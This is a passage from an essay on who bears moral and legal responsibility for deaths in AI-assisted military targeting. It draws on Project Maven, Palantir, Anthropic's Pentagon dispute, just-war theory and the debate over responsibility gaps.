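In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on causation. They ask how essential a contribution was, and whether the contributor knew or should have known it would assist a wrong. "Should have known" is the important part for engineers. Nobody in a design office could have known about the school in Minab, but anyone working with the American target database could have learned that it had old entries, since congressional auditors had criticized it in 2020. An engineer needs to know only what kind of mistake the software is likely to make and what happens to people when it does, not which building it will get wrong.

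### The protest at Google

In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's contract for Project Maven and promise never to build technology for war. Google had been helping the Pentagon recognize objects in drone video. Google said the work was for "non-offensive" uses, that the software only flagged images for people to review, and that it relied on open-source tools available to anyone. The employees replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily put it to other uses, and wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

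About a dozen Google employees resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defense secretary, objected that the same software might have saved hundreds of soldiers or civilians from attack. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

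The programmers of the open-source library bear almost no responsibility for an air strike, because the library has many uses. A team that adapts it to drone footage for a single customer has chosen the use, so that defense is weak for them. Google's point about human review was accurate, but it didn't make the work harmless. In the 2019 raid in Syria, after Google had left, Maven flagged a vehicle that people had missed, and a commander attacked it. By 2026 the system was also ranking and recommending targets, much as the letter's signers had feared.

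Anthropic can use the same defense for Claude in general, but less easily for its arrangement with the Pentagon, because it had loosened its usual terms for national security customers.

### "Someone else would have built it"

Shabibi recounts that Palantir took Google's place when Google left Maven, and that Maven kept growing. Something similar seems to have happened with Anthropic. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has a commercial reason to reassure customers, but nobody has shown that either company's departure prevented a strike.

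So an engineer who stays may well fail the difference test, like the bomber crew with a second aircraft close behind. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such a choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. If only outcomes count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the important fact that George himself would be making the weapons.

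How easily a worker can be replaced affects what refusing would achieve. It doesn't change what they have done if they accept, and a hired killer can't defend himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job. But being easy to replace affects whether someone has a duty to refuse. An engineer whose family depends on the salary, and who would be replaced within a week, has a better excuse for staying than one whose resignation would stop the project.

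Replacements are also seldom identical to the people who left, and may come later or be less careful. If the people who worry most about civilians resign, those who worry less will finish the software. A company that can replace one employee may also be unable to replace a group. Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers refused in 2018 to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and that managers postponed it. One engineer refusing alone would probably have achieved nothing.

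### "The customer decides"

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, says it is up to military customers to decide who makes which decision, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*. After Minab, the company similarly denied responsibility for the underlying data and for finding faults in it. A spokesperson said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, not Palantir, had listed the school as a military site, and two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. But by Torpey's account, the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. A company that sells recommendations should at least make sure users know what the software hasn't checked. Palantir bears some of the blame if its training or sales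 material led some users to expect warnings about outdated records, and much less if they simply assumed Maven would warn them.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for contradictions or reasons to disqualify the target. They have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This shows that such checks were technically possible, but not that the Pentagon had asked for them earlier or that Palantir had refused. American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But the change weakens Palantir's defense in future cases, because the company can't easily supply a tool for finding faults in intelligence and still say that finding them isn't its job.

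The military's freedom to reject a recommendation doesn't absolve the company of responsibility, because the military bases its decision on what the company's product shows. For the same reason, an officer's approval doesn't absolve the analyst.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Amodei refused.

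Amodei argued in a public statement that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to partly autonomous ones, and accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either prohibited use, but wanted no supplier to limit what it could lawfully do. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who sets the limits, rather than about any planned weapon.

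On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Officials worried about more than the contract. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that they "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorized. Pirate Wires adds that the administration's fears about who controls the technology had grown because of an update that crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier that can change its software in the middle of a war. But this is a much weaker reason to treat a company as a security threat for openly asking for two restrictions than it is to control updates or buy from another supplier.

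Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal designations against it, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticizing its views. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed three major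 rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

### Where a ban on full autonomy draws the line

Anthropic's ban would not have protected the school in Minab. People approved that strike, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Even if Claude had ranked the school first on the target list, using it would not have broken the ban as long as an officer approved the strike.

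Suppose a model ranks 1,000 buildings as possible targets and reviewers have time to check only the top 300. They may approve a strike on the house ranked 290th, but they never review the one ranked 310th. A small change in the model's ranking could switch the two houses and put a different family at risk, even though a person still approves every strike and no weapon is autonomous.

Villar argues that militaries use decision support partly to win public acceptance. People distrust machines that kill by themselves, and a human signature makes the same targeting look careful. That motive is hard to prove, and militaries also have an obvious practical reason, since their analysts have more data than they can review. But Villar is right that a signature can reassure the public without protecting anyone.

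The ban is still useful, because a wrong recommendation kills nobody until a person accepts it, and careful reviewers do catch mistakes. It is also fairly simple, so a company can write it into a contract. A rule about the ranking itself would need more detail. It might let a model translate and search reports, but forbid it to rank people for attack unless tests had measured its errors and reviewers could open the original sources. Anthropic would need to know a great deal about classified operations to enforce such a rule, and the Pentagon objects most to that kind of involvement. Lawmakers or the military itself could write the rule more easily, because they are entitled to see how officers use the system.

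The line is reasonable for a supplier that can't see what happens after delivery, but it is a poor guide to whether the supplier's model helps decide who dies.

### Taking part to make targeting more accurate

Engineers may also take part because they think the software will spare civilians. In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) argued that protecting human rights requires working with institutions whose work is in tension with some of those rights. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026) quotes Karp as saying that the United States can now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly".

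The argument is sound in principle. Software that checked every address against public listings would probably have found the school. An engineer who insisted on that feature before the war could have saved more lives than one who resigned over the contract.

Whether more accurate software saves lives overall depends on how the military uses it. Suppose better software cuts the share of wrong strikes from 10 to 5 percent, and commanders then increase the number of strikes from 100 to 300. The number of wrong strikes would rise from 10 to 15. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London quoted by MyJoyOnline, warns that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets.

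The best available figures come from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, after its makers had trained it on thousands of hours of local drone footage. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts for the two years before and after:

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
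| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to more deaths per strike. Neither figure measures Maven's effect, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which attacks used AI. Maven might have prevented some deaths, but the figures don't support the claim that it made the campaign safer for civilians. An engineer who joins for that reason should ask the military for error rates as well as assurances.

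### Criminal liability

Prosecutors would find it hard to convict a programmer for a mistaken strike. A programmer can be an accomplice only if the strike was a crime, and it is disputed whether the Minab strike was one. The UN's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it acted recklessly and its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Even if a court agreed, the Rome Statute requires someone who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. That standard could cover a programmer who wrote code to pick out civilians, but not one who left out a check on old data. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a less demanding standard and convicted people who knew that they were substantially assisting a crime.

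A British military court drew a similar distinction in 1946, when it tried three men from the company that had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. It sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy to death because they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The court's legal adviser had told the judges that even if Drosihn knew, he wasn't guilty unless he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries. By that reasoning, executives who kept supplying a targeting system after learning that an army was using it to commit crimes would be far more likely to be convicted than the engineers who wrote it, and the labelers would face almost no risk.

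## Whether theories of killing built on the person who fires find the decider

The British court sentenced two men to death over Zyklon B, though neither had released any gas. Judges who ask who knowingly made a killing possible can fairly easily hold suppliers and planners responsible. Much of the ethics of war starts instead from a soldier who faces an enemy and fires. Philosophers borrowed this starting point from self-defense, where one person threatens another and the main question is who may kill whom. It also fits the common belief that killing someone is worse than helping someone else kill.

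Two hypothetical strikes can test whether such theories also identify the people who decide who dies. In the first, an informant whose tips have been right nine times out of ten tells a commander that a baker makes rockets. The commander reads the file and orders the baker's death. AI chooses only the hour and the aircraft for the attack.

In the other case, five officers adopt a rule that the air force may bomb the home of any man whose phone records score above 80 out of 100 for similarity to those of known fighters. In tests, nine out of ten men flagged this way were fighters. The software flags 400 men. One is a taxi driver who scores 83 because fighters often ride in his cab, and an officer approves his name after a brief review.

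In both cases a crew bombed the coordinates it received. Both men were civilians, which a day of checking would have shown. The evidence against them was equally strong, so the strikes differ mainly in how each man became a target.

### Soldiers as equals, and soldiers as individuals

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern defense of the traditional view. *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan 2004) explains that this view separates the decision to go to war from conduct in the war. Soldiers on both sides have "an equal right to kill" each other, whether or not their country is right to fight, because people who bear arms endanger others and so lose their right not to be attacked. In this view, "innocent" means harmless rather than guiltless.

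Walzer knew that self-defense alone couldn't support this equality. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun is guilty of murder, because the robber had no right to rob the bank. Walzer thinks soldiers in an aggressive war are different and that "their war is not their crime", because states coerce and persuade them until they have practically no personal choice.

The equality of soldiers does not permit anyone to kill a baker or a taxi driver. Soldiers remain responsible for how they fight, and Walzer also holds commanders responsible for what their soldiers do. But his reasons for excusing soldiers fit the crew, who were under orders and knew only coordinates, much better than they fit the five officers, who had test results, time and the freedom to write a different rule. Walzer mainly contrasts leaders, who answer for the war, with soldiers, who answer for their conduct in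 it. The five officers are somewhere in between, since they set the rule for finding victims across a whole campaign.

McMahan rejects the equality of soldiers. Someone who fights back against a villain becomes dangerous to the villain, but hardly anyone thinks the villain may therefore kill the defender. So being dangerous can't be enough to lose the right not to be killed. An unjust war may also begin with a surprise attack on an army that hasn't mobilized and threatens nobody. McMahan accepts that pressure and ignorance can excuse soldiers, but an excuse reduces blame without making the act permissible. Some soldiers could not have known that their cause was unjust, others could have found out, and a few knew, so each answers individually for taking part.

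In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, McMahan judges whether someone is liable to attack by their moral responsibility, not by whether they pose a threat. This makes planners easier to identify, because a person can be responsible for a threat without touching a weapon. If the war is unjust, everyone from the people who wrote the rule to the crew does wrong by taking part, even when they hit real fighters. But the theory is mainly about who may fight and whom they may kill, so it does little to show which of these people made the decision about the taxi driver.

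McMahan (2007), in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants*, also denies that soldiers can pass responsibility to their country by claiming to act only as its agents. McMahan argues that when soldiers can't tell whether they are doing right, the moral risk favors refusing over obeying. The argument concerns soldiers who are unsure about their cause, but it seems relevant to a crew that trusted a list. A crew that knows one name in ten is wrong can't defend a mistaken strike simply by saying it didn't know that this name was wrong. But refusing every strike would spare nine fighters for each civilian, so whether the risk favors refusal depends partly on what those nine would do next.

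### Killing and enabling

Suppose soldiers will shoot ten hostages unless a villager tells them where a deserter is hiding, and they will kill the deserter if they find him. Many people who think the villager may tell them would hesitate to say that the villager may shoot the deserter to save the hostages. If they are right, it takes a stronger reason to override the duty not to kill than the duty not to enable a killing. Haque's argument about civilians who contribute indirectly to a war relies on a similar intuition.

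In a kill chain, this idea puts the strictest duty on the crew, which knows the least. That is awkward but possible, since a strict duty can fall on someone badly placed to keep it. The idea is less useful for comparing blame, because it concerns how much it takes to justify a death. Nothing justified killing either of these men, although the evidence may partly excuse the people involved. A planner can also violate a weaker duty very seriously, for example by exposing 40 civilians to attack.

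The planners also probably did more than enable the killing. They seem closer to a commander who sets a killing in motion by ordering it than to a shopkeeper who may enable a murder by selling a rifle. The approving officer is harder to classify. If approval releases the aircraft, it resembles an order. If the aircraft will take off unless somebody objects, the officer is more like a guard who fails to stop an intruder.

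### Three questions in one

The verb "kill" adds to the confusion. Blomberg mentions philosophers who think a person hasn't killed anyone if somebody else's intentional act comes in between. On that view, Stalin didn't kill Trotsky, because Ramón Mercader wielded the ice axe. Many people would still say Stalin killed him. Blomberg's argument doesn't depend on who is right about the word, since Stalin could be responsible for the killing either way.

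When a soldier picks out an enemy and shoots, one person performs the killing, chooses the victim and answers for the death. It is easy to assume that these always go together, but in the two strikes they don't:

| Question | The baker | The taxi driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who performed the killing? | The crew | The crew |
| Who chose the victim? | The commander | Unclear: five officers wrote the rule, software applied it, and another officer approved the name |
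| Who answers for the death? | Mainly the commander, for acting on one tip without a further check | At least the five officers and the one who approved, depending on what each could have known and changed |

Even the strike on the baker can cause a death that nobody chose. Suppose his sister visits on Tuesday evenings, and the software schedules the strike for a Tuesday evening because an aircraft is free then. The sister dies because of the timing, although the commander chose only the baker as a target.

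### Control through an organization

In 1963 Claus Roxin, a German scholar of criminal law, proposed that a person can commit a crime through an organization. For Roxin, the perpetrator is whoever controls the crime. People can control a crime by carrying it out themselves, or by forcing or deceiving somebody else into it. Roxin argued that people at the top of a hierarchy can also control a crime when their subordinates are interchangeable. If one subordinate refuses, another takes over, so the superior can count on the result without knowing who will produce it.

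Roxin was thinking partly of Eichmann and partly of a Soviet agent who had killed two Ukrainian exiles in Munich. A German court had convicted the agent only as an accessory, reasoning that the officials who had sent him were the real perpetrators. Under Roxin's theory, both the agent and the officials were perpetrators.

Argentine judges used the theory in 1985 against leaders of the military junta, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice used it in 1994 against East German leaders over killings at the border. In 2008, in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, judges at the International Criminal Court adopted a version that required the leader to control a hierarchical organization whose members comply almost automatically. The court's 2019 conviction of another commander, Bosco Ntaganda, rested partly on it. One of the court's judges, Christine Van den Wyngaert, had objected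 in 2012 that the Rome Statute covers crimes committed through another person, whereas an organization consists of many people with wills of their own.

The theory fits the baker's commander well as an account of control, because any crew would have dropped the bomb. It fits the five officers only to the extent that approval is nearly automatic, so they have more control when the approving officer rejects fewer names.

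The theory probably covers neither strike as a matter of criminal law. Courts have used it against leaders who intended crimes, and Roxin required the organization to operate outside the law. An army whose members may refuse unlawful orders doesn't normally meet that condition.

### Acting on one plan

Other theories treat a strike as something several people do together. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, people act jointly when each intends that they act together, their individual plans fit together, and they all know this. On Kutz's account of complicity, people need only do their own part intentionally.

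Blomberg describes some narrower views that suit an army better, but thinks none of their conditions is necessary. David Atenasio holds that a leader is responsible for a follower's act only if the leader has authorized the follower to act on the leader's behalf. Eric Wiland looks for joint action in which the follower takes direction from the leader. Daniel Story holds that a leader can be responsible when the follower acts directly on the leader's intention.

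All three connect the commander to the baker's death, because the crew carried out the commander's intention to kill that man. The taxi driver is a harder case. The five officers authorized attacks on men who scored above 80, and he did. But they adopted the score to find fighters, and he wasn't one, so he fell under the wording of their authorization but outside its purpose. The commander was also wrong about the baker, but clearly authorized that death, because the order named the baker. Only the approving officer authorized an attack on the taxi driver by name.

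### Targeting as shared work

Ekelhof doubts that there is usually one ultimate decision to find. Ekelhof's ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons*, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended weapon and an aim point. The pilot flies to the release area without seeing the target, and a computer suggests when to release the bomb. Satellite signals then guide it. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or works out whether the attack is lawful.

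A theory built around the pilot would have left out most of the decisions long before software began nominating targets. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people, and would ask how the military as a whole keeps control of its critical decisions.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, extends the idea to machines by locating agency, the capacity to make choices and act, in the interaction between people and software rather than in either alone. Some arrangements leave people more room to choose than others, and a person who enters only at the end may provide only the appearance of control. Bode also thinks it is a mistake to treat machine agency as separate from people, because designers build their own choices into the software.

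These accounts describe the taxi driver's death better than a theory about the crew does, but they don't easily distinguish it from the baker's. Many people worked on both strikes, and a chart of who did what would show the commander as one participant among a dozen, although the commander alone picked the baker. Bode's range of arrangements helps distinguish the two, since the baker's strike left people more room to choose. But neither account gives a rule for when a share in the work makes someone responsible for the death, and an army could use the word "distributed" to suggest that nobody in particular is to blame.

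### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. This rule doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because nobody can fully predict or control what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

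Matthias argues that the obvious remedy of having a person check every result wouldn't work for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, because nobody would need the program if an expert were always available. An army has a similar problem when it uses software because it can't investigate 400 men itself, although checking a name usually takes less work than finding one.

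*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) applies the argument to war. In its example, an autonomous drone deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers couldn't control what it would learn and may have warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong targets. The commander who sent it didn't control its choice. Punishing the drone makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but can't fully understand the morality of killing. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

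Sparrow sees a version of the problem even when a person makes the final decision, as when a fighter pilot relies on AI to mark which aircraft are hostile. The officer who approved the taxi driver as a target was in much the same position. But Sparrow's main argument applies only to machines that act on their own ends, and software that scores phone records has none. Sparrow accepts that a weapon that is merely unpredictable can be treated like long-range artillery. The officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for it. By that standard, there is no gap in responsibility for the taxi driver's death, because the five officers knew that about one name in ten would be wrong.

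Some replies to the responsibility gap appeal to rank. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already assigns responsibility to people at different levels, so a weapon's creators and their civilian and military superiors can be held responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, even without causing it. The taxi driver's family could then hold that person to account, but that person might have had nothing to do with choosing him as a target.

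### Responsibility for the terms of use

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that commanders do have enough control to be responsible. In Himmelreich's definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order that meets two conditions:

- If the person gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the person does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

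A commander who sends an autonomous drone to attack legitimate targets in a region controls whether there is any risk of bombing, but not whether the drone bombs a particular truck, since it might easily have found another. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer is plainly responsible for the death, despite not controlling which captive dies.

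The baker's commander controlled what happened to a particular man. The five officers controlled at least a risk, which they had learned from their tests amounted to about 40 civilians among 400 names. They may have controlled more, because if the scores already existed, setting the cut-off also determined that the software would flag the taxi driver, leaving only the officer's approval undecided.

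In Himmelreich's sense, a person can be responsible without being to blame. If the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers after an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die, the head must explain the decision but may have done nothing wrong. The five officers owe at least an explanation of this kind. They are also to blame if they could have required a day's checking for each name and didn't.

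Wood (2026) similarly looks for control in limits that people set beforehand. If an anti-tank weapon can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers, a careful user can still keep it away from building sites or launch it at night, when nobody is driving a bulldozer. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people write the rules, and the "firing loop", where a machine carries them out. He argues that human control depends on the first. A weapon used this way extends its user's will even if nobody can recall it.

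Wood worries more about decision support than about autonomous weapons, because automation bias can lead people to hand over their judgment even when they approve every strike. On this view, the scheduling software extends the will of the baker's commander, while the approving officer may have handed the decision about the taxi driver to a machine. An autonomous weapon with tight limits could therefore be under better human control than a target list on which an officer has approved every name.

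Wood's warning about the officer is convincing, but it doesn't settle how much the five officers controlled. Wood thinks writing rules for decision support is fundamentally different from setting limits on a weapon, because the weapon's user must think through the whole engagement in advance, while the person using decision support sees the machine's answer first. But people who write a targeting rule can also think it through in advance. They could limit it to one district for one night and require recent evidence for each man. The rule that caught the taxi driver was flawed because it covered everyone and relied on a score that doesn't distinguish people who meet fighters from the fighters themselves.

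### Whether anyone chose the taxi driver

Nobody picked out the taxi driver the way the commander picked out the baker. The five officers wrote the rule without him in mind, and he happened to fit their description. The approving officer later saw his name and could have spared him. That was a choice about him, though not much of one if the officer had only a minute and no way to notice the mistake.

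The five officers hadn't read the names, but that does little to reduce their blame. The commander took a one-in-ten risk of killing a civilian, and they took the same risk 400 times.

It may matter more to the family. Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. The commander can tell the baker's family that an informant accused the baker. The five officers can explain why they chose 80, but perhaps nobody can explain which calls raised the taxi driver's score to 83. Sparrow also objects to anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. The rule is far more selective than a mine, but this objection partly applies to it too.

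*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. The taxi driver's family could also complain on this ground, because the rule puts most of its risk on civilians who meet fighters through work or family and have probably done nothing to deserve it.

Himmelreich leaves open what happens when several people decide together. Suppose the five officers want cut-offs of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, and settle on the middle value, 80. Each of the three who wanted 80 or less could have saved the taxi driver by asking for 85 instead, which would have raised the middle value to 85. But if all five want 80 and one switches to 90, the middle value is still 80 and the taxi driver still dies.

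Three officers therefore pass the difference test when the group is divided, and none pass when it is unanimous. But agreeing with one another can't clear all five of responsibility, because together they could have chosen another number and each helped choose this one. The International Criminal Court's test for people who commit a crime together has a similar weakness, since it asks whether each could have frustrated the crime by not playing their part. The officer who argued for 90 and lost has a better defense than the others, but not a complete one if he or she then helped put the rule into effect.

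A committee at least considers the whole rule, but in a large organization one office might choose the training examples, another the cut-off and a third the places where crews may attack. The office that sets the cut-off may assume that analysts will spend a day on each name, while the office that permits strikes on homes may assume that the list contains only senior fighters. Each choice could be reasonable if those assumptions were true. When the choices are divided this way, nobody chose the taxi driver or the combined rule that led to his death. But somebody had the authority to make the offices compare their assumptions before the first strike, and that person can be to blame without having written any part of the rule.
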